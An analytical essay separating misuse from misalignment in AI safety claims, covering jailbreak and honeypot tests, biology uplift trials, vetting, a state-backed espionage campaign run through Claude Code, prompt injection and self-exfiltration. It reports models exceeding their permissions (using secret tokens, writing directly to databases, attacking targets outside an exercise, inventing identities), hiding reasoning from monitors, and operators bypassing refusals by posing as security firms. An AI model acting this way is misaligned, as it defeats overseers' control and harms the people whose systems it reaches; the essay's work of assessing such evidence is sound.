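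The Act also covers far smaller harms than those OpenAI's framework counts as severe. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore have to assess a danger under California law that its own policy on severe risks doesn't cover. To meet its legal duties, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which applies alongside the older framework. OpenAI notes there that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

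In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Outsiders are beginning to get more direct evidence about withheld models. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's safeguards, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. None of these claims depends on keeping malicious customers out, because all four concern the model's own conduct or its detection.

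In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

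## Models that cannot act but can still help someone do harm

Withholding tools from a model does not limit a customer who reads its answer and breaks into a shop himself. The developer of the flaw-finding model might still defend its chat service by saying that the model has no tools, so it can't log in to the shop's server and damage it. This mistake is the reverse of the one in the argument from non-release.

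The model behind a chat service can still affect the world, but only through the customer. An engineer who reviews an overnight agent's repairs rejects the harmful ones, whereas a thief using the chat service keeps the exploit and ignores the advice on how to fix the flaw.

### What a limit on tools achieves

A thief may need only a minute to run an exploit that a model has written. If the developer takes away the model's tools, the thief loses help with a step he can easily do himself. The restriction hinders him more if the crime consists of thousands of separate actions, because an agent would then save him a lot of work.

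Tools also affect the quality of a model's advice, since a model that can run code can test an exploit before handing it over. In the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that software which lets a model plan and call tools can make it more capable. But users can often run the tools themselves and paste the results into the chat. The review cites a survey of specialised biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, advanced models may also help users find ways round restricted tools or approximate their functions using published papers and open-source software.

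### What the person has to supply

The no-tools argument looks most plausible for biological weapons, because an attacker has to do far more than run a program. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They thought that information about creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen.

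An attacker therefore needs opportunities beyond access to an AI model, and other people can deny him some of them. DNA is the clearest example. Somebody has to turn a digital sequence into a physical molecule, and many people order theirs from commercial suppliers. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. Suppliers can screen orders, but screening has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can design dissimilar sequences with the same function.

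Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting from AI, while their lack of expertise and laboratory skill holds them back. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same advice. Automation could eventually replace some of the skill. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA correctly by following scripts written by an OpenAI model. A chat model without tools can write such a script, and a user with access to the robot can run it.

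### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much advice from a model helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters did not limit what the models could teach. The study's two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, had seats on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

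Participants had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no teachers or written procedures. Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance. It was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

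Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

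After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Because the model shares information between tasks, good results in cell culture raise its estimate for tasks that hardly anyone completed.

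The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because at the success rates Hong and colleagues observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The trial is better evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues' records suggest why. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task. Beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

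The models' test scores would have suggested a much larger effect. One of the trial's researchers noted in a commentary published by METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps novices a lot with tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices such tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

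| What the novices did | Success or accuracy with AI, relative to internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, as estimated by the combined model (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Computer-based biology problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. The gap still fits the idea that a model can supply knowledge much more easily than laboratory skill. Zhang's control group had the internet and did far worse, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about the internet and suggests that finding information is easier than using it correctly.

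The trial understated the difficulty of a real attack in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and let people attempt the tasks separately. Supplying the materials also meant that the trial couldn't measure any help AI gives people in obtaining them. There is some evidence from outside biology that AI can give this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted, describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to draft emails that hid the real customers for controlled goods.

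### Newer models and the developers' own judgements

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest study is a small planning exercise by the AI company Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes asking novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says the study is not statistically significant. It also says that laboratory trials for more capable models are in their early stages.

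Reflection compares Beam with Kimi K3 to judge how much risk Beam adds to what is already available. This works for deciding whether to release one model, but it can hide risk that builds up over many releases. If each of ten successive models made novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but novices would end up about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were before the first.

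Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that trials like Hong's understate the risk, because frontier models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners could follow a model's guidance, and they may fail to even when the guidance is accurate. But the models in their trial often gave wrong guidance, and newer models may no longer do so.

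Anthropic sorts its models' chemical and biological capabilities into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, explains that Anthropic already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The open question is therefore whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent assessments.

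The company's judgements differ by model:

- In June 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5's uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons to be limited, and noted uncertainty.
- In the same month, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but judged that it had not reached CB-2.
- In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

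These judgements can be consistent with Hong's result because they concern newer models, and a company that has to choose its safeguards before a trial finishes has good reason to assume the worse outcome. The risk depends heavily on the size of the uplift. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. The upper end of Hong's interval for a typical task is well below fivefold, but nobody has a laboratory estimate for the models now on sale.

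### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company banned the accounts it linked to them, but says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. In the two cases about toxins, it says it banned the accounts because the users were in regions where it does not offer Claude.

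In one case, a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The request came through a reseller that disguised its customers' locations and later sent refused prompts to a more permissive model. In another, a researcher planning work on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic judged their help mostly clerical. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

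Anthropic says that evaluations cannot show concretely that anyone would ever use a model's capability to develop weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applied that caveat to the five cases. But Anthropic offers the cases as the evidence that evaluations can't provide, though they don't show that anyone was building a weapon either.

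They do show who can turn advice into action. These were working scientists, and some had the laboratories, samples and training that Hong's novices lacked. Controlling the model's tools does almost nothing to stop such people. Anthropic can instead deny them access to a capable model, but it struggled to do even that, since the reseller got back in within days of the bans.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, similarly called for limiting such models to trusted researchers. An identity check would not be enough, because someone seeking a weapon may be a real scientist, so Anthropic also wants information about users' institutions. Even an honest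 scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed their work was basic or defensive.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an answer leads to harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have, which explains why Anthropic's classifiers had such trouble. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone to open a malicious page. The email itself can look like any other urgent message. A model asked to write it isn't shown the page, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing every email. Similarly, a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. AI Snake Oil concludes that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the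 model, for example in email scanners.

The argument supports checks on users. Narayanan and Kapoor favour reviewing an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, over judging each request alone. A developer can also give the model information about the account, as OpenAI does when Astra refuses more requests from accounts rated higher risk. This is consistent with the argument, because the information still has to come from outside the model.

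They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong to produce whoever asks. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. Detailed help with pandemic viruses could reasonably count as another exception, since hardly any customers need it and refusing everyone would do little harm. But a safeguard inside the model depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to identify dangerous variants.

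The argument does not carry over well to a model that acts by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. In misuse, the missing information is the user's purpose, which the user has good reason to hide. When the overnight agent uses a password that its instructions forbid, it breaks a rule it was given, and following that rule doesn't depend on knowing anyone's purpose. The tendency to break such rules goes with the model from one setting to another, so part of safety is a property of the model. This is why Anthropic's simulated exercise could give such different results for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 under the same conditions.

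A model acting by itself can also lack important facts, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it mistook a real company for a legitimate target. But in that case, the people who had the missing information wanted the model to have it and could have listed the permitted addresses in its instructions. A developer can't do this when the missing information is a criminal's secret plans.

The setting still matters when a model acts alone, since a disposition to misuse passwords does no harm where there are no passwords to find. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the traditional engineer, who assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, with researchers who study whether a model could evade human control in general. The overnight agent needs both kinds of assessment, because its developer has to know how the model tends to behave in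 many settings, including ones it hasn't seen, and what it can reach on this particular network.

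## Evidence used for the wrong argument

A developer that sells the flaw-finding model and also runs it overnight needs evidence about its customers, the model's tendencies and the network the model works on. Each result can be sound and still be cited for a claim it has no bearing on. The arguments from non-release and from a lack of tools make this mistake without any test results, but the mistake is harder to notice when someone quotes a percentage.

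### Refusing a request and leaving a target alone

Two of OpenAI's published results for Astra are easy to confuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the honeypot tests, Astra never tried to reach the off-limits targets, while Sol did so 56% of the time.

A refusal rate measures how a model responds to requests for forbidden help. Suppose the developer of the overnight agent had a refusal rate like Astra's and wrote: "Our model turns down more than nine in ten attempts to make it attack something, so it is very unlikely to attack our servers." The refusal rate would not support that conclusion, because nobody asks the overnight agent for forbidden help. Staff ask it to repair a login page, which it should agree to do, and the danger is in how it does the repair.

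According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds jailbreak tests of this type by having other AI models write a fixed set of prompts meant to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra has simply learned to spot familiar attacks. OpenAI expects the earlier models to do badly on prompts that target them, which probably explains some of the gap between 59% and 91.5%. The tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the public product, so they measure only one of the layers of protection a customer would have to get past.

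OpenAI built the honeypot tests from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of capture-the-flag exercises. It hid a second flag outside the assigned target, for example in an internal store of Python software with a security flaw. Reaching this flag was about as hard as solving an easier ExploitGym problem, so a model that kept failing at its assigned problem could still get a flag by attacking something it was not supposed to attack. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, so it had plenty of reason to look for a flag elsewhere.

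| | Jailbreak tests | Honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the harm | An attacker posing as a user | Nobody |
| What the model is asked to do | Something forbidden | A permitted exercise that may be impossible |
| What counts as success | Refusing | Leaving the off-limits system alone |
| What a good result supports | Users will find it harder to get dangerous help | The model tends to stay within its task |
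| Opportunity during the test | The attacker can put requests to the model | The off-limits system is within the model's reach |

As the last row shows, neither figure is evidence that the model lacked the opportunity to do harm. OpenAI deliberately put the flawed software store within reach, because a test of restraint is useless if the model couldn't have done the harmful act. To show a lack of opportunity, testers would have to block the route to the store and then have someone try hard to get through.

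Using Astra's perfect honeypot score as evidence about misuse by criminals is also a mistake, because a model that never attacks anything on its own initiative might still help a thief who asks.

The zero is limited evidence even about Astra's own conduct. OpenAI points out that the test covered only two planted services during unusually difficult exercises. In another OpenAI test, which put obstacles such as access errors in the agent's way in a simulated workplace, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

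The system card also includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool's responses, so nothing real was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some runs it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to win over the project's developers. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

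The new wording greatly changed Astra's behaviour, but the simulated connection was still open, so its opportunity was the same. A developer could fairly cite the drop from 12% to 0.4% as evidence that clear instructions work on this model, but not that the model has no way out. The institute adds that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and says it doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

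### Trusted customers and unasked actions

Vetting produces evidence about users. If a developer checks the identity, employer and record of everyone who uses its model, it has some reason to think that none of them will ask for help with a crime. But an agent working for one of them can still do something nobody asked for.

OpenAI has data on its own employees, whom it has good reason to trust as users. It took 54,218 tasks that staff had previously given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the final turn of each, again with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. The monitor flagged 73 (0.135%) for Sol.

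In one of Astra's flagged cases, an employee asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. In another, an employee asked it to add fake users to a test workspace. The usual route rejected the request, so Astra used administrative access to write the users directly into the database. Both requests were ordinary, and more thorough background checks on the employees would not have prevented what Astra did.

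At Astra's rate, the 100,000 overnight runs in the invented example would produce about 63 such flags a year. A flagged run may do no damage, and OpenAI's tasks may be very different from the overnight repairs. The count could also be too low, because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement from 73 to 34 may therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

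Honest customers also give vague instructions. OpenAI tested this with simulated office software, where similar-looking files, ambiguous requests and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests. Adding a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval reduced that rate to 8.0%, and reduced Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. A trustworthy customer is a safeguard when approving actions, provided that the agent asks and the customer is there to answer. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often tried to ask for permission but sometimes went ahead when it received only automated messages.

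Vetting can increase the danger from the model itself. A security firm with approval for Daybreak Red gets a model that refuses less, and it will probably connect that model to clients' live systems, because authorised break-in tests require it. Suppose such a firm asks an agent to test 20 addresses on a hospital's network, and the agent finds a password that also opens the machine that runs the pharmacy, which is not one of the 20. The developer's identity checks on the firm and the terms the firm signed don't help predict whether the agent will log in to that machine. Relevant evidence would include how often the agent goes outside its scope in similar tests and whether the hospital's network would block it.

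### Capability tests designed around a criminal

Capability tests can mislead in the same way. OpenAI designs its tests around what an adversary could extract from a model, so it uses the highest settings and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools). It adjusts the tests to the access it expects the adversary to have. If it planned to publish the weights, for example, it would test what further training could add.

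This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could do with the model. But the developer's own agent may have more resources than the criminal, including the company's source code, internal tools, a great deal of computing power and many copies of itself.

Here is an invented case. Testers give the flaw-finding model the tools that a well-funded criminal could buy, and it breaks into a hardened test server in 1 of 50 attempts. The developer concludes that the model can't reliably attack hardened servers and connects it to its own network. One night it sets 50 copies to work there. If each copy tried to break into a similar server and had the same 2% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is

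1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Copies aren't really independent, which would lower the figure. But they can read source code that the criminal never had, and they might share what they find. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared information during the attack on Hugging Face, and testing one agent alone would not have measured what they could do together.

Tests designed around criminal users are also likely to leave out skills that matter only to a misaligned model. For example, a model acting against its developer usually has to hide things from the developer's staff, which it doesn't need to do when writing an exploit for a customer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects this difference by having separate risk tiers for cyberattacks and for loss of control, which covers a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive and avoid detection. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control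 tiers as exploratory, so they are a less settled basis for a safety argument than the cyber tiers.

Conversely, a developer that tests its model only with the tools its own staff use may miss what a criminal could do by retraining stolen weights. The safest course is to test under both sets of conditions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, already asks for this. It says that developers' tests should at least match the skill of the relevant misuse actors, and should also match the tools and scaffolding the model is expected to have in use, which the Code defines to include use by the developer.

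### Tools and release strategy under one heading

The same Code is less careful when it lists where risk comes from. It sorts the sources of risk into model capabilities, model propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and a third group called "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". That group has 13 entries. They include:

- access to tools, computing power and physical systems
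- release and distribution strategies
- the level of human oversight
- how easily an adversary could remove the model's guardrails
- the number of users
- the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model.

Access to tools is an affordance in Apollo Research's sense. The motivation of malicious actors plainly isn't, and a release strategy mostly determines who can use the model. The Code doesn't strictly call either of these an affordance, because its list also covers "other systemic risk sources". But it doesn't mark which entries are affordances, and its glossary doesn't define the term. The AI Frontiers article *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is clearer than the list, because it explains affordances with the example of access to tools.

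Pooling misuse and misalignment risks matters when an assessor gives them a single rating. Suppose a developer closes its public chat service and keeps only fifty vetted firms as users. Expected attacks by users fall from 2 a year to 0.02. Suppose it also gives its overnight agents so many extra passwords that the harmful act becomes possible in every setting instead of half of them. The agents' expected harmful acts rise from 1 a year to 2. The total falls from 3 to 2.02, so an assessor who looked only at the total would report an improvement, even though the risk from the company's own agents had doubled.

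Other parts of the Code make this mistake less likely. It names "user access" and "affordances" separately among the events it suggests should prompt a new round of lighter tests. It also treats loss of control and cyber offence as different risks, and the European Commission expects developers to write scenarios for each risk they identify. An assessor who starts from the scenarios has to say who or what causes the harm and can then pick out the relevant entries, so they are less likely to go wrong than one who starts from the list.

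The list could also affect what regulators learn. Developers that follow the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes a description of their model's affordances. Without a definition of the term, a developer could describe its vetting programme and leave out the passwords it gives to its own agents. I would not expect a careful regulator to accept that, but the wording does little to prevent it.

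### When evidence carries over

Some evidence does support both arguments, because some safeguards act on the content of a request or answer, regardless of who or what is behind it. For example, OpenAI counts two of its safeguards against malicious users, robustness and usage monitoring, as further evidence that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm.

Suppose the overnight agent gets stuck on a repair and decides it needs an exploit. If it asks a second model to write one, that model's refusal training applies to the agent much as it would to a thief. If the agent writes the exploit itself, a classifier that reads its output can block the code, whatever the agent's reason for writing it. Evidence that the classifier catches most exploits is therefore relevant to both misuse and misalignment.

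There are several limits on how far this goes:

- The safeguards have to be switched on. Developers often turn them off for capability tests and loosen them for staff and approved security firms, and those are the settings in which an agent has the most power.
- The harmful act has to look harmful. Using a password found in an old file, or deleting a log, can look like routine administration, and a classifier trained to spot requests for exploits may let it through.
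- Refusal training is weak protection against a model's own decisions, because no user is making a request that it could refuse.
- Banning an account stops a customer. It does nothing about an agent that the developer runs itself.

The measured rates may not apply to requests from agents either. OpenAI's jailbreak prompts are attacks by an adversary. An agent asking another agent for help would probably describe a real repair job, with real code attached, and the second agent might be much more willing to help. OpenAI would have to measure refusals again, with agents making the requests, before using the 91.5% figure for this purpose.

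For these reasons, OpenAI is right to say only that the safeguards may "complement" the misalignment claims, not that they can replace them. It is also right to leave trust-based access off the list, because identity and employment checks can't be used to vet a model.

Measures that protect the model's weights carry over better. The Code asks developers to set up alerts for any copying of unreleased weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Such an alert should go off whether a spy, a dishonest employee or the model does the copying. The Code's other measures against insiders are more specific. Background checks are for people, and sandboxes are meant to stop a model from smuggling itself out. The Code lists both under "insider threats" but gives each its own purpose.

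Evidence that a model lacks a capability transfers best between misuse and misalignment arguments. If a model couldn't find flaws in code even with every tool and permission, it could neither give a thief a new exploit nor use one itself. Testers would have to check both whether the model can carry out an attack alone and whether it can help a person do so, since a model that fails alone might still supply the one step the person was missing.

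### Five questions for a safety claim

Anthropic's experience suggests breaking safety arguments into small pieces. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the company wrote its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had expected to make three broad arguments, from capability, alignment and control. But the capability argument was dubious, because current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Anthropic instead described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, defended a few dozen smaller claims, and explained how those claims kept the risk low for each of the nine.

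The work took about six months and involved asking hundreds of people who would notice if the model did something strange, and how fast those who noticed would react. It also found a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered in two or three of the nine cases. A broad argument about control could easily have missed this problem.

Few readers of a release announcement can do that much work, but they can ask five questions of each claim in it:

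1. Which agent might do harm?
2. Which harmful act does the claim cover?
3. In which setting?
4. What removes the opportunity?
5. Who tested that, and did they really try to get through?

The following release statement for the flaw-finding model is invented.

> "In jailbreak tests, our model refused 95% of harmful requests. We give access only to security firms we have vetted. Our testers, using the best tools available to criminals, could not get the model to break into a hardened server. The agent makes its overnight repairs on a copy of our code with no connection to live servers. Red teamers who took the agent's place for three weeks could not reach a live server. The model therefore has no opportunity to cause harm."

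| Claim | Agent | Act | Setting | What removes the opportunity | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused 95% of harmful requests | A malicious user | Getting forbidden help | Unclear whether it is the version on sale | Refusals, some of the time | Not stated, and no word on effort |
| Access only for vetted firms | People outside those firms | Any misuse through an account | The commercial service | Vetting | Not stated |
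| Could not break into a hardened server | A criminal using the model | A break-in | A test with criminals' tools | Nothing, since this is about capability | The developer's testers |
| Overnight repairs cannot reach live servers | The model | Damaging a live server | Overnight repairs | The missing connection | Red teamers in the agent's place |
| No opportunity to cause harm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |

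The claim about overnight repairs is the best of the five because it answers every question and the red teamers were certainly trying. But nobody tested whether the engineers who install the agent's repairs would notice a harmful one.

The refusal rate would be more useful if the developer said how long a skilled attacker needs to get an answer. The claim about vetting would be stronger with evidence that rejected applicants can't get access another way, such as through an approved firm's stolen account. A customer can learn little from the failed break-in about what the model could do on the customer's own network, where it might have source code and passwords that the testers didn't give it.

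The developer's conclusion about the model during a single job doesn't follow from its three claims about people who might misuse the model. None of these claims covers an agent that a vetted firm connects to a client's systems. With the evidence it has, the developer could say that its red teamers found no direct route from the overnight sandbox to a live server, and that it has not yet tested the route through its engineers.

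## Cases that involve both a malicious person and an acting model

A thief with an account and an agent running overnight with a password need different safeguards, and so far they have mostly appeared separately. In some cases, though, a person intends harm and a model does much of the work, or a model pursues a goal that requires something only a person can do. Classifying these cases as misuse or misalignment is less useful than asking whose aim leads to the harm, whose capability and opportunity make it possible, and which limit would prevent it.

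### A user who directs an agent to attack

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

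The group chose the aim of the attack. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms running defensive tests. The case is therefore misuse, although the model carried out most of the attack.

Both sides contributed capability. Claude did the technical work, and the group supplied the software that coordinated many copies of Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. A state-backed group can presumably hack without AI, so most of its uplift was probably in speed and scale.

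The group's accounts let it use the model, and the group's computers let the model attack. Anthropic controlled the accounts but not the computers. The developer of the overnight agent can take away the agent's password or network connection, but Anthropic couldn't do that here because the attackers had connected the tools themselves. It could only refuse or block particular outputs, or close the accounts.

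Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, during the ten days it took to map the operation. Banning an account stopped both the person and the agent, because the agent couldn't run without the account. But some of the intrusions had already succeeded, and Anthropic has evidence that the group had given its access to victims' networks to other teams, which the bans did not stop.

An earlier identity check might have exposed the operators' story as false, since the story was about who they were. But a state-backed group has the means to set up a convincing company, so vetting would probably have slowed this group rather than stopped it.

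### An outsider who hijacks someone else's agent

Some attackers need no account. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text where somebody else's agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as instructions. Suppose the overnight repair agent reads bug reports from the public, and one of them tells it to send customer records to an outside address. The staff who run the agent and everyone with an account are honest. The outsider has the aim, and his opportunity is that the agent reads what he writes. The agent has the capability, and it has the opportunity to send the records because it can open them and connect to the outside.

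In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting deliberate attacks. They treat a prompt injection as a security breach that leads to a safety failure. Safety flaws can also weaken security. A model that is too trusting, which they count as a safety flaw, is easier to manipulate.

They explain the division with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver can recalculate it to see whether noise has changed anything. A checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can calculate a new one. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

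The same gap appears in evidence about agents. A long record of ordinary runs without harm is weak evidence that an agent resists hijacking, because an attacker chooses what the agent reads and can keep trying. If the repair agent obeyed one planted instruction in 1,000, an outsider who could send 2,000 independent reports, each with a planted instruction, would have about an 86% chance of hijacking it at least once.

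Checks on account holders can't break this chain, but limits on the agent can. For example, the agent that reads public reports might have no access to customer records, or a person might have to approve anything it sends outside. OpenAI counts an agent that an outsider has subverted on the model's side of its framework, which is sensible because the effective limits apply to the agent. Some of the evidence still has to come from the misuse side, since testing for hijacking takes people who write hostile text and try hard to make the agent obey it.

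### Stolen weights and a model that copies itself

Whether a thief steals a model's weights or the model copies them to an outside computer, the developer has no account to close, and its monitors and refusal filters no longer apply.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that someone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the position of its designers, able to train it further and remove its safeguards. They also note that organisations with large security budgets, such as the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches.

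Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists self-exfiltration among eight pathways to catastrophe from misalignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), this means that the model gets hold of its own weights and runs on outside computers without supervision. A related pathway is a "rogue internal deployment", in which a misaligned model hides inside Anthropic's own systems. In that case, the developer still owns the machines and can switch them off once it finds the copy.

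Anthropic argues that it would probably catch either event and limit the damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doubts that the company can reliably stop future models from escaping, and he rejects its argument that it could contain the harm afterwards. His second objection seems harder to answer, because a developer's best tools for limiting harm depend on controlling the computers the model runs on.

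A limit on how much data can leave the machines that store a model's weights would slow both a thief and a model trying to copy the weights out. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the machines can send out no more than two gigabytes a day, copying them would take 500 days. If the limit holds, the developer has more than a year to notice.

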